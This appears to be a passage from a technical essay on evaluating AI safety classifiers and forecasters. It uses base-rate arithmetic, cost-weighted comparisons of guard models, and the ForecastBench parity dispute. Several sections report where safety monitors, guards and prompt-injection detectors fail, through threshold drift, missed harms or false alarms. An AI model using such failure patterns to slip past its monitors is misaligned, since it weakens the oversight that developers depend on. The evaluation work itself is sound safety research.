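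| Threshold probably low, no upper limit | Score with weights of 1/*t* | 0.043 | 0.046 | Infinite penalty if an event follows a forecast of 0% |
| Many users, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Brier score | 0.0168 | 0.0099 | Mostly reflects thresholds that few people worried about rare harm would use |
| Room for only ten holds | Bad candidates among the ten | 1.8 | 10 | Ranking depends on the size of the quota |
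| Base-rate forecast must score zero on every sample | Winkler's rule, with the base rate fixed in advance | 0.71 | 0.25 | For rare events, nearly all the weight is on thresholds below the base rate |
| Yes/no calls, where constant forecasts must tie | Peirce's score | 0.82 | 0.50 | Matches the user's costs only if the threshold equals the base rate |
| Reviewers choose what to investigate | Share of the cost saved (here 5%) | 13 units | 9.5 units | Payment depends on a few incidents |
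| User acts on the most likely of several classes and all errors are equally bad | Brier score with a penalty for wrong calls | – | – | No clear evidence that it selects better classifiers |

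## Scoring a safety classifier at the base rate it will meet

In the release example, 2% of candidates are bad. Harmful requests to a chatbot may be much rarer, but developers often test safety classifiers on sets in which about half the items are harmful. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which makes it 97% accurate on a balanced test set. It then screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful.

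- It catches 95 harmful requests and misses 5.
- It flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999 false alarms.
- Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct.
- It is right about 99.0% of all requests, but allowing everything would be right about 99.99%.

The classifier's two error rates are the same as on the test set, and only the base rate has changed. To decide whether the classifier is worth using, a developer needs to define harm, judge how bad each type of error is, and estimate the base rate.

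### Defining harm and setting the costs

A miss rate depends on what the test counts as harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several guards, which are models trained to moderate requests or outputs. One, ShieldGemma, missed 50.2% of the harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and the test covered many more, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it detects those four.

Labels can also be wrong. Hu asked two language models to relabel 25 items from each of six data sets without seeing the original labels. On the Aegis data set, the two models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less with the original labels (0.68 and 0.61). *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable portion of its guard's false alarms were on requests that arguably deserved a flag, and concludes that the actual false-alarm rate is lower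 than the measured one. That may be right, but rechecking only the false alarms can never make a guard look worse. A fair audit would also recheck a sample of the items on which the guard and the labels agreed.

A chatbot may refuse a harmful request that the classifier misses, so *Beyond AUROC* (2026) treats its detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful outputs prevented.

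Suppose we assign a loss of 1 unit to a wrongful refusal, 200 to a miss and 0.2 to a human check of one request. These numbers are invented, like those in the release example. Allowing everything then gives a loss of 100 × 200 = 20,000 units per million requests, while refusing every flagged request gives 9,999 + 5 × 200 = 10,999. A developer who chose by accuracy would drop the classifier and incur almost twice the loss. But if a miss were less than about 105 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (9,999/95), dropping the classifier would be the right choice.

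### Estimating the base rate

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find something this rare. Ten thousand random requests would contain one harmful request on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

The share of requests that the classifier flags is also a poor guide to the base rate. Suppose it flags 1.11% of traffic. A developer who assumes that it catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would infer a base rate of about 0.12%. But a base rate of 0.01% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1% would produce the same share of flags. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the assumed false-alarm rate can therefore make the estimate about twelve times too high. Labelling errors can also inflate the estimate. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless request in a thousand as harmful, they will add about 1,000 false cases to the 100 real ones in a million requests.

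Checking a random sample of flagged requests works better. In a sample of 1,000, reviewers would find about nine harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 95 harmful requests caught, with a standard error of about 31. The developer still has to use the test set to estimate how many harmful requests the classifier misses, because a sample of unflagged requests would almost never contain one.

Base rates also vary widely between services and definitions. In *TWGuard* (2026), a pool of real-world data from Taiwan that kept its natural proportions was 7.2% unsafe. At that rate, 88% of the example classifier's flags would be correct.

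### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

A classifier trained and tested on balanced data gives probabilities that are far too high for rare events. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, set out the correction, which is simplest in odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen). If the base rate is *b*₀ on the test set and *b* in use,

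odds in use = odds on the test set × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] ÷ [*b*₀/(1 − *b*₀)].

On a balanced set, the odds that a request is harmful, *b*₀/(1 − *b*₀), are 1. With 100 harmful requests in a million, the odds, *b*/(1 − *b*), are 1/9,999. On the balanced set, 95 out of 96 flags from the example classifier are right, which is odds of 95. In use, the odds that a flag is right are 95/9,999, or a probability of 0.94%, the same as the direct count. The same correction changes a score of 99% on the balanced scale to a probability of 0.98%.

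The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a request is harmful, given its score, are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. The correction changes the base-rate odds but keeps the likelihood ratio. It therefore assumes that harmful and harmless requests in use each look like their counterparts in the test, and that only the mix of the two differs.

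Flores, Smith and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for many diseases, because the disease produces the symptoms. It makes no sense for weather, where today's conditions produce tomorrow's rain. Harmful requests are closer to the medical case, since a user's purpose shapes what they write. But "harmless" covers everything from homework to crime fiction, and the mix of these can differ greatly between a test set and a service.

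The difference can be large enough to reverse a decision. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors' thresholds to flag 1% of one pool of user prompts. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a second pool, although the researchers filtered both pools in the same way. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 2% would mean 19,998 wrongful refusals. Refusing every flagged request would then lead to a total loss of 20,998 units, slightly more than the loss with no classifier.

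If the assumption holds, the developer can set the threshold by weighing the harm from each kind of error. Without human review, refusing does less expected harm than allowing when the corrected probability is above 1/(1 + 200), or about 0.5%. This threshold corresponds to 98% on the balanced scale, so a developer who kept the usual 50% cut-off would refuse far too many requests.

When the base rate is uncertain, Flores, Smith and colleagues average a classifier's net benefit over a range of base rates, spaced evenly in log odds. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000. In the example, the average isn't needed to choose between refusing flagged requests and allowing everything, because refusing them has a higher net benefit at every base rate above about 1 in 20,000, provided the 95% and 1% rates hold.

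### What the usual metrics leave out

**F1**, which combines precision and recall, is 0.97 for the example classifier on the balanced set and 0.02 in use. *CHILLGuard* (2026) uses F1 as its core metric, partly because accuracy can mislead when harmful items are rare. That objection to accuracy is fair, but F1 implicitly weights misses against false alarms in a ratio that the developer didn't choose and that changes with the score. F1 equals twice the number of hits divided by the number of flags plus the number of harmful cases. Flagging one more request with probability *p* of being harmful adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator, so it tends to raise F1 only if *p* is above half the current F1. When F1 is 0.93, that threshold is 47%, which treats a miss as about 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm. When F1 is 0.02, the threshold is 1%, which treats a miss as about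 100 times as bad.

**Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate** doesn't depend on the base rate if the mix of requests within each class stays the same. But it doesn't show whether the chosen false-alarm rate is acceptable. Suppose a second classifier catches 92% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate and 60% at 0.05%. It ranks below the first classifier at 1%, but at the stricter threshold it would raise 500 false alarms and miss 40 harmful requests, for a total loss of 8,500 units, compared with 10,999 for the first classifier at 1%.

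For some guards, no stricter threshold is useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before it answers and gives 99.8% of items a score at or very near 0 or 1. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

**Calibration error** is usually the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, after sorting the predictions into bins by confidence. A forecast that always gives the base rate has no calibration error, so a low value doesn't show that a classifier can tell harmful items from harmless ones. In Hu's test, the general-purpose model OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking (0.127) but missed the most harmful items (54%). Rescaling the models' log odds by one constant per model cut their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any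 decisions. Calibration error on balanced data also doesn't measure calibration in use, where a score that correctly meant a 99% chance of harm on balanced data means a 0.98% chance.

**ROC area** doesn't account for the threshold or how harmful each kind of error is, as the comparison of A and B showed. Flores, Smith and colleagues add that, for a calibrated model, it is equivalent to accuracy averaged over a range of base rates that the model's own scores determine. The average therefore covers different base rates for models with different scores, and the developer doesn't control which ones.

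None of these metrics allows for passing a case to a person. Sayin, Yang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* that most classifiers in business use have that option. If a correct answer is worth 1 and passing a case on is worth 0, accuracy scores a wrong answer as 0 too, so guessing never scores worse than passing the case on.

### Human review as a third action

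In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the best rule for a classifier that can decline to decide. With the costs above and a corrected probability *p*, the three actions have these expected costs:

- Allowing the request costs 200*p*.
- Refusing it costs 1 − *p*.
- Reviewing it costs 0.2, if the reviewer always decides correctly.

Reviewing has a lower expected loss than allowing when *p* is above 0.1%, and than refusing when *p* is below 80%. In general, if the losses from a miss, a wrongful refusal and a review are *M*, *F* and *h*, the two thresholds are *h*/*M* and 1 − *h*/*F*. As *h* rises, the thresholds move towards each other. They meet when *h* = *FM*/(*F* + *M*), which is just under 1 unit here, leaving only the 0.5% threshold between allowing and refusing.

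All of the example classifier's flags have a probability of 0.94%, so the developer should review them:

| Policy | Wrongful refusals | Misses | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Refuse every flagged request | 9,999 | 5 | 0 | 10,999 |
| Review every flagged request | 0 | 5 | 10,094 | 3,019 |
| Review 2,000 flagged requests, refuse the rest | 8,018 | 5 | 2,000 | 9,418 |

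If reviewers wrongly allowed a tenth of the harmful requests they saw, the loss from reviewing every flagged request would rise by 1,900 units but would still be less than half the loss from refusing them all.

The last row shows the effect of a limited review budget. When the classifier gives finer scores, the developer should spend the budget where review reduces expected loss most compared with the better of allowing and refusing. The reduction is greatest at the single threshold, where allowing and refusing have the same expected loss. That threshold is 0.5% here, or 98% on the balanced scale.

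Evaluations often send reviewers the least confident cases instead, those closest to 50%. Hu found that reviewing the least confident half of the items cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo. That rule suits a balanced test that counts both kinds of error equally. In the example, however, a request that scores 50% on the balanced scale has a corrected probability of 0.01%. Allowing it carries an expected loss of 0.02 units, a tenth of the loss assigned to a review. Half of a million requests is also far more than most review teams could read.

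*SIRF* (2026) describes a working system with two cut-offs. An older model flags suspicious users, and SIRF then escalates the clearest bad cases, releases the clearest good ones and leaves the rest under the existing controls. It automatically escalates about 10% of flagged cases. The paper presents these results as evidence that the system runs in production, not as a measurement of how much it helps.

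### Two guard evaluations, ranked by cost

Hu combined seven public data sets into one test with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. All the models judged the same items. The comparison of four guards left out one data set, on everyday moral judgments, because it falls outside what guards are meant to detect. Hu also gives a formula that adds false alarms to misses, weighted by the base rate and by how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. This formula ranks guards in the same order as net benefit does.

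The last two columns apply that formula to 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, with a wrongful refusal costing 1 unit:

| Guard | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Accuracy on a balanced set | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 80% | 82 | 393 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 73% | 88 | 540 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 88% | 141 | 239 |
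| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 82% | 202 | 352 |
| No guard | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100 | 1,000 |

At a cost ratio of 10, Llama Guard 3 does best, and both WildGuard and Aegis do worse than having no guard. At a ratio of 100, WildGuard does best and Llama Guard 3 falls to third. Accuracy on a balanced set gives the same order as the ratio of 100 because it weights harmful and harmless requests equally. At a base rate of 1%, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so equal weighting treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it treats a miss as 9,999 times as bad.

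With 1% of requests harmful, the best choice depends on how many times worse a miss is than a wrongful refusal. Using no guard is best below about 7 times, Llama Guard 3 between 7 and 35, WildGuard between 35 and about 790, and refusing every request above that. ShieldGemma and Aegis are never the best choice. ShieldGemma is better than Llama Guard 3 only at ratios so low that using no guard is better still, and WildGuard makes fewer errors of both kinds than Aegis.

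The same check changes one of Hu's conclusions. Among the six general-purpose models, Hu prefers OLMo when at most 5% of content is harmful, because it raises the fewest false alarms. But OLMo has a lower expected loss than Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest of the six, only when allowing all content would have a lower expected loss than using either model.

These rates are rough guides to performance in use. Some of the harmless items came from a data set designed to provoke wrongful refusals, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms. The training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlapped with part of the test, which may have inflated their scores. The one-point gap in false alarms between Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, on about 600 harmless items, could easily be due to chance.

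In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 2,275 items about finance, medicine and law, where technical language can disguise a harmful request. They report F1 at each guard's default setting, and recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. Their own guard, ExpGuard, had the highest F1 for prompts, at 93.3 out of 100, and caught 86.2% of harmful prompts at the 1% false-alarm rate. The losses below are for the other seven language-model guards that classify prompts. They are again based on 10 harmful prompts in 1,000, and on whichever of the two false-alarm rates gives the lower loss.

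| Guard | F1 | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 67.0% | 78.2% | 43 | 268 |
| Aegis, defensive version | 82.9 | 43.5% | 75.4% | 66 | 296 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5 | 22.7% | 35.3% | 87 | 697 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 35.5% | 50.6% | 74 | 544 |
| Aegis, permissive version | 70.5 | 46.0% | 75.6% | 64 | 294 |
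| Llama Guard | 59.3 | 37.8% | 71.4% | 72 | 336 |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3 | 20.5% | 54.8% | 89 | 502 |

ExpGuard ranks first at both ratios, and would cost 24 units at the lower one and at most 148 at the higher one. The order of the other guards stays the same, except that ShieldGemma moves from last at the lower ratio to fifth at the higher. F1 ranks the guards very differently, placing Llama Guard 2 third although it is sixth or last by cost. F1 penalizes a guard for a badly chosen default threshold, whereas the costs are calculated on the assumption that the developer can change the threshold. The two versions of Aegis differ by 12 points of F1 but have almost the same cost. Differences between default thresholds may also explain much of the reversal in Hu's results.

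A developer can't always move the threshold. *Poly-Guard* (2025) points out that several commercial guards return a verdict without a score, so their default error rates are the ones that matter.

ExpGuard leads partly because Choi and colleagues built its training data in much the same way as the test. When they retrained it without the specialist material, its F1 on prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, about one point above WildGuard's.

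### How a test can raise a score without lowering costs

The choice of test items can decide which detector ranks higher. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless items, so it would look almost perfect on a test that contained only attacks. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless items but caught none of the directly harmful requests. If 1% of a test set were such requests and the rest were harmless, this detector would still be about 95% accurate.

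Choi and colleagues average F1 over six public sets of prompts. One of them, HarmBench, contains only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on it. Llama Guard 3 scores 98.9 on HarmBench. Its average over all six sets is 78.9, compared with 75.5 for the defensive version of Aegis. Without HarmBench, both guards average about 75.

Dropping borderline cases also raises scores. Hu left out statements that human raters had placed in the middle of a five-point toxicity scale. Choi and colleagues kept an item only if at least two of three language models assigned it to the same category, which removed 4.8% of the specialist items they had generated. Both choices make the labels more reliable, but users will still send borderline requests. Suppose 5% of a balanced test set is ambiguous and the example classifier classifies half of those items correctly. Removing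 them raises its accuracy from 94.7% to 97% without changing the errors it makes in use.

When a general-purpose model does the classifying, small changes in its instructions can greatly change its error rates. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's false-alarm rate on the moral judgments rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from about 80% to 2%. A developer who tries several wordings and reports the best result on the same test set will overestimate how well the classifier works on new requests.

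Setting a threshold on the test set causes the same problem. Choi and colleagues report overall recall figures that equal the unweighted averages of those for finance, medicine and law, which suggests that they set a separate threshold for each field. The legal part has 540 items, so at most five harmless ones determine its 1% threshold. A deployed guard would need one threshold for all inputs, or a reliable way to recognize the field first.

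A threshold that produces no false alarms on one set of harmless cases can produce many on another. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), the threshold for each of two models produced no alerts on 192 harmless cases. On 192 new harmless cases with different request templates and source formats, the same thresholds flagged 7.8% of cases for one model and 35.9% for the other. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because a true false-alarm rate above about 1.5% would rarely give zero alerts in 192 cases.

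A classifier's false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless prompt it meets. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activity. When the researchers set the threshold using harmless prompts with alarming words, one simple monitor flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack. The model's own refusals, used as a detector, flagged only 4% of them.

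*Beyond AUROC* uses a better procedure. It sets thresholds on one group of real users' prompts and measures the false-alarm rate on a separate group. It also repeats this with 200 curated prompts, where a 1% false-alarm rate means only two false alarms.

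## Scoring AI and human forecasters against a reference

Tests of AI forecasters mix questions about wars, inflation and football, so no single base rate can serve as the reference. Many of these questions already have a public forecast, such as a betting price, which an entrant can copy. To judge an entrant's score, a reader has to know the score an entrant would have got by copying those forecasts.

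### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a continuing test of language models run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe its two kinds of yes/no question. A new round every two weeks has 250 of each:

- **Market questions** come from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.
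- **Dataset questions** come from templates that a program fills in from public data series. One asks whether the 30-year expected inflation rate will be higher in a year's time.

The overall score is the average of the scores on the two kinds. On the Tournament leaderboard, entrants may use any tools they like, and the prompts for market questions include the site's own forecast, usually ten days old. (Some of the sites average people's forecasts instead of running a market, but "price" will do for both.)

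The human comparison comes from about forty superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI entrants have joined at different times since and answered different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour whoever had the easy ones. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the correction:

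adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For a market question, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 60% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.16. A forecaster who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.04, which is 0.12 better than the market. If the price had been 90%, the same forecast would have scored 0.03 worse than the market.

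Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute fits a model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster's effect and a question's effect. Forecasters who answered both old and new questions link the two sets, but the link can be weak. GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison relied entirely on extrapolation through other models.

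### The Brier Index

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a rescaled score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes 50 as an "uninformed guess". Like Metaculus's baseline, that score is far too easy to beat when events are rare. In the release example, always saying 2% gives a Brier score of 0.0196, whose square root is 0.14, so the index is 86. Forecaster A's index is 87 and B's is 90. A's forecasts save the developer 260 units compared with the base-rate forecast but score only one point higher on the index.

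Taking the square root also makes the Brier score improper. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, which rewards reporting 0% or 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper, then withdrew the claim when readers objected. They showed that the distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions, each with a true chance of 70%, the best report is very close to 70%.

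The incentive to misreport fades much more slowly for rare events. With 100 candidates, each with an independent 2% chance of causing an incident, reporting 0% for every candidate gives the best expected index (87.29, against 87.15 for an honest 2%). With 1,000 candidates, the best report is about 1.95%. ForecastBench averages over hundreds of questions before taking the root, so it ranks entrants exactly as the adjusted Brier score does. But a developer who used the index on a small batch of release reviews would reward reviewers for reporting a 0% chance of an incident.

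### What subtracting a reference changes

If all forecasters answered the same questions, subtracting the market's score from each of theirs can't change their ranking, because the same number is subtracted from every score. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench.

The subtraction does change where zero is. In the July 2024 round, GPT-4o with the price in its prompt had the best Brier score of 130 model set-ups, at 0.100. The price itself scored 0.069, so the best set-up was about 0.03 worse than the price, and the other set-ups were further behind.

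A forecaster who scores worse than a market price may still know something the price leaves out. Suppose the developer gets B's forecasts free, as a market price, and uses them as the reference. A's Brier score is 0.0069 worse than B's, yet switching from B to A cuts the developer's costs from 210 units to 140. If the ten candidates B is certain about are all among A's 100, combining the two forecasts also improves on B's log score by 0.0147.

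Vaticinus Research measured this kind of contribution by comparing how well two statistical models fitted the outcomes, one using only the price and the other using both the price and the forecast. Adding any variable improves the fit a little by chance, so they subtracted the improvement expected from chance. Over about 371,000 forecasts, language models improved the log score by only about 0.001 per forecast, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09.

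The result for models is well supported, although it comes mainly from the Institute's own standard runs. Systems that outside teams built with research tools did slightly better, at 0.004, but most of that came from one round. The human figure is based on 23 people and 56 questions. When Vaticinus Research compared both groups on those questions, the gap was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. The preprint is self-published, and its authors develop forecasting systems.

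### The copier line

Writing under a pseudonym in August, Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* what a forecaster would score on the Tournament leaderboard by only copying market prices. The average difficulty of the market questions was 0.0769 on 11 August. A forecaster who matched the price on the due date would have that adjusted score, and an index of 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and its Brier score is 0.0076 worse, so copying it gives an index of (1 − √0.0845) × 100 = 70.9.

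| Forecaster, on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Best AI entry, from the company Cassi AI | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Repeating the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Repeating the price shown in the prompt | 70.9 |
| The Institute's own model runs, price shown | 68.1 |
| The Institute's own model runs, no price shown | 51.5 |

These lines follow from the Institute's published method. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty and that the prices shown are typically ten days old. The arithmetic also reproduces the leaderboard's index of 75.6 for superforecasters, who beat the due-date price by 0.0173 and so have an adjusted score of 0.0769 − 0.0173.

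The last two rows show how much of a good score can come from the prompt. The Institute's models gained more than 16 points when the prompt included the price, and would have gained nearly three more by submitting that price unchanged. Bastani and colleagues had already reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown.

Dominus also tested 527 entries one by one. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The test uses the adjusted score, so it compares each entry with the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the older price that entrants were shown. The newer price is harder to beat, so some of the 442 might not do significantly worse than the older one.

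The lack of a significantly better entry also doesn't show that no entry is better than the market. To pass the correction on its own, an entry with Cassi's margin of error would need to beat the market by about 0.033. Without the correction, two entries do significantly better than the market: Cassi, by 0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results can be read without the correction because other people had named both entries before the analysis. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but is weaker for Cassi, which the Institute had singled out for its high score, partly on the same results.

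The size of the superforecasters' lead is uncertain too. Dominus puts the market's Brier score on their questions at 0.100, while Vaticinus Research puts it at 0.131 on almost the same set. They used prices from different days, which may explain part of the difference between the two scores.

The copier line must be recalculated for each date. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market did not change. Newer questions were harder for the market, which raised the average difficulty that the Institute adds to everyone's score.

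### The dispute over parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

The evidence for parity was a set of p-values for the hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A high p-value means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and this test can't detect small ones. On market questions, Dominus's intervals imply that Cassi leads by about 0.005 with a standard error of about 0.012, so either side could be ahead. The Institute acknowledged that many of the intervals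 overlap substantially and that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. It said the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, had already criticized the benchmark in April. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that headlines about AI parity relied on a preliminary leaderboard covering only dataset questions. On market questions, superforecasters then led by 80.3 to 75.8, and the company calculated that the AI's error was about 50% larger (0.059 against 0.039). That percentage depends on the average difficulty added to both scores. With August's higher average, the same AI's error would be only about a third larger.

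Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied to the July claim with three main objections.

The human scores are a snapshot from 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's own method uses teams that keep updating. That difference is a good objection to the claim that AI has caught up with the best human forecasting, but it matters less to someone choosing between an AI system and a few individual experts.

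Good Judgment also objected that nobody had checked whether the top systems were just copying market prices. The copier line answers part of this objection, since even a system that copied the price on the due date would score 72.3. Copying alone therefore doesn't explain Cassi's 76.6, though luck might explain some of the difference. A system can also start from the price and improve on it. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their written reasons.

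Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In its main example, they put the chance of a September 2025 cut at 100% when the market's estimate was in the low 90s. Going from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, and one meeting can't show whether that certainty was justified. The company adds that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in its client work, but admits the sample is small.

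The Institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would remove the two-year gap. Good Judgment expects the round to settle little if the forecasters again work alone and can't update their forecasts.

### Leaks, bets and question mix

ForecastBench uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. Many other tests save time by using questions about past events and trying to keep the outcomes from the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) lists the ways this fails. One is that the choice of questions can give away answers. If a 2025 test of already resolved questions includes whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be "no", because a "yes" couldn't have been confirmed before 2026. In one published data set, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in a way that made forecasting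 unnecessary, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

Search tools also leak information from after the forecast date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about US electoral politics, which the phrase only became associated with in 2021. A leak like this can make a system look better than every reference, because it gives the system information about the outcome that the market price on the forecast date didn't reflect.

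Correlated questions can also let a forecaster with a worse expected score win. Suppose every question in a test depends on one election with even odds, and each event has a 90% chance if one side wins and 10% if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A forecaster who bets on one winner and says 90% throughout scores 0.09 on average if that side wins and 0.73 if it loses. That averages 0.41, much worse than the honest forecaster's score, but the bettor still wins half the time. With many entrants, the top scorer may therefore be someone who guessed the election correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, but found no clear evidence that current models bet this way.

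They also criticize the mix of questions. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions in their breakdown, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. Averaging Brier scores also gives uncertain questions more influence on the ranking. Suppose a test has 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the other questions scores 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate of the rare events but cuts the score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15 scores 0.099 and ranks higher. The first forecaster is nevertheless more useful to someone who needs warnings of rare accidents.

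### Betting returns

Paleka and colleagues suggest reporting market profits too, since a forecaster can't make money by agreeing with the price. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, did this in a test called Prophet Arena. They gave the models the same news and prices for 1,367 events on the exchange Kalshi, 76% of them in sport. A simulated bettor spent $1 on every yes/no contract, buying "yes" if the model's probability was above the price and "no" otherwise. An average return of 1 means the bettor broke even.

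These are six of the 24 rows in their results, which cover 23 model set-ups from 2025 and the market price:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Average return | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 | 6 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 3 | 0.899 | 10 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | 0.864 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | 0.982 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | 0.970 | 2 |
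| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.884 | 14 |

Over all 24 rows, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.17. Noise may explain much of that weakness, since the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1's return, 0.982 ± 0.093, includes most of the other returns. The results therefore don't show that a good Brier score is useless to a bettor. No model made money, and the bettor would have done better by keeping the dollar, but the rule didn't allow that.

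A return is the result of one particular decision problem. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, so it is worth buying when the probability is above the price. In the cost-loss model, the price is the decision threshold. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the true chance is 60% and the price is 50 cents. A forecast of 45% has a better expected Brier score than one of 90% (0.2625 against 0.33), but it loses money on average because it is on the wrong side of the price, while the 90% forecast makes money.

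The ranking of A and B changes with the price in the same way. Suppose the developer bet on each release candidate by the Prophet Arena rule. If every "yes" contract cost 2 cents, A's forecasts would return 1.82 and B's 1.50. At 20 cents, A's would return 1.23 and B's 1.28, because A's 18% forecast would be too low to justify buying "yes".

Which forecaster a bettor prefers also depends on their attitude to risk. Yang and colleagues show that a bettor who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of their money should put a share *p* of each dollar on "yes" and 1 − *p* on "no", where *p* is the forecast probability of "yes". At a price of *q* for "yes", the dollar becomes *p*/*q* if the event happens and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that amount equals the forecast's log score minus the price's. So at 2 cents this cautious bettor would prefer B, who has the better log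 score, while a bettor who cares only about average return would prefer A. In Prophet Arena, dividing returns by their volatility moves Claude Opus 4.1 from first place to 14th.

### What a buyer of forecasts should ask for

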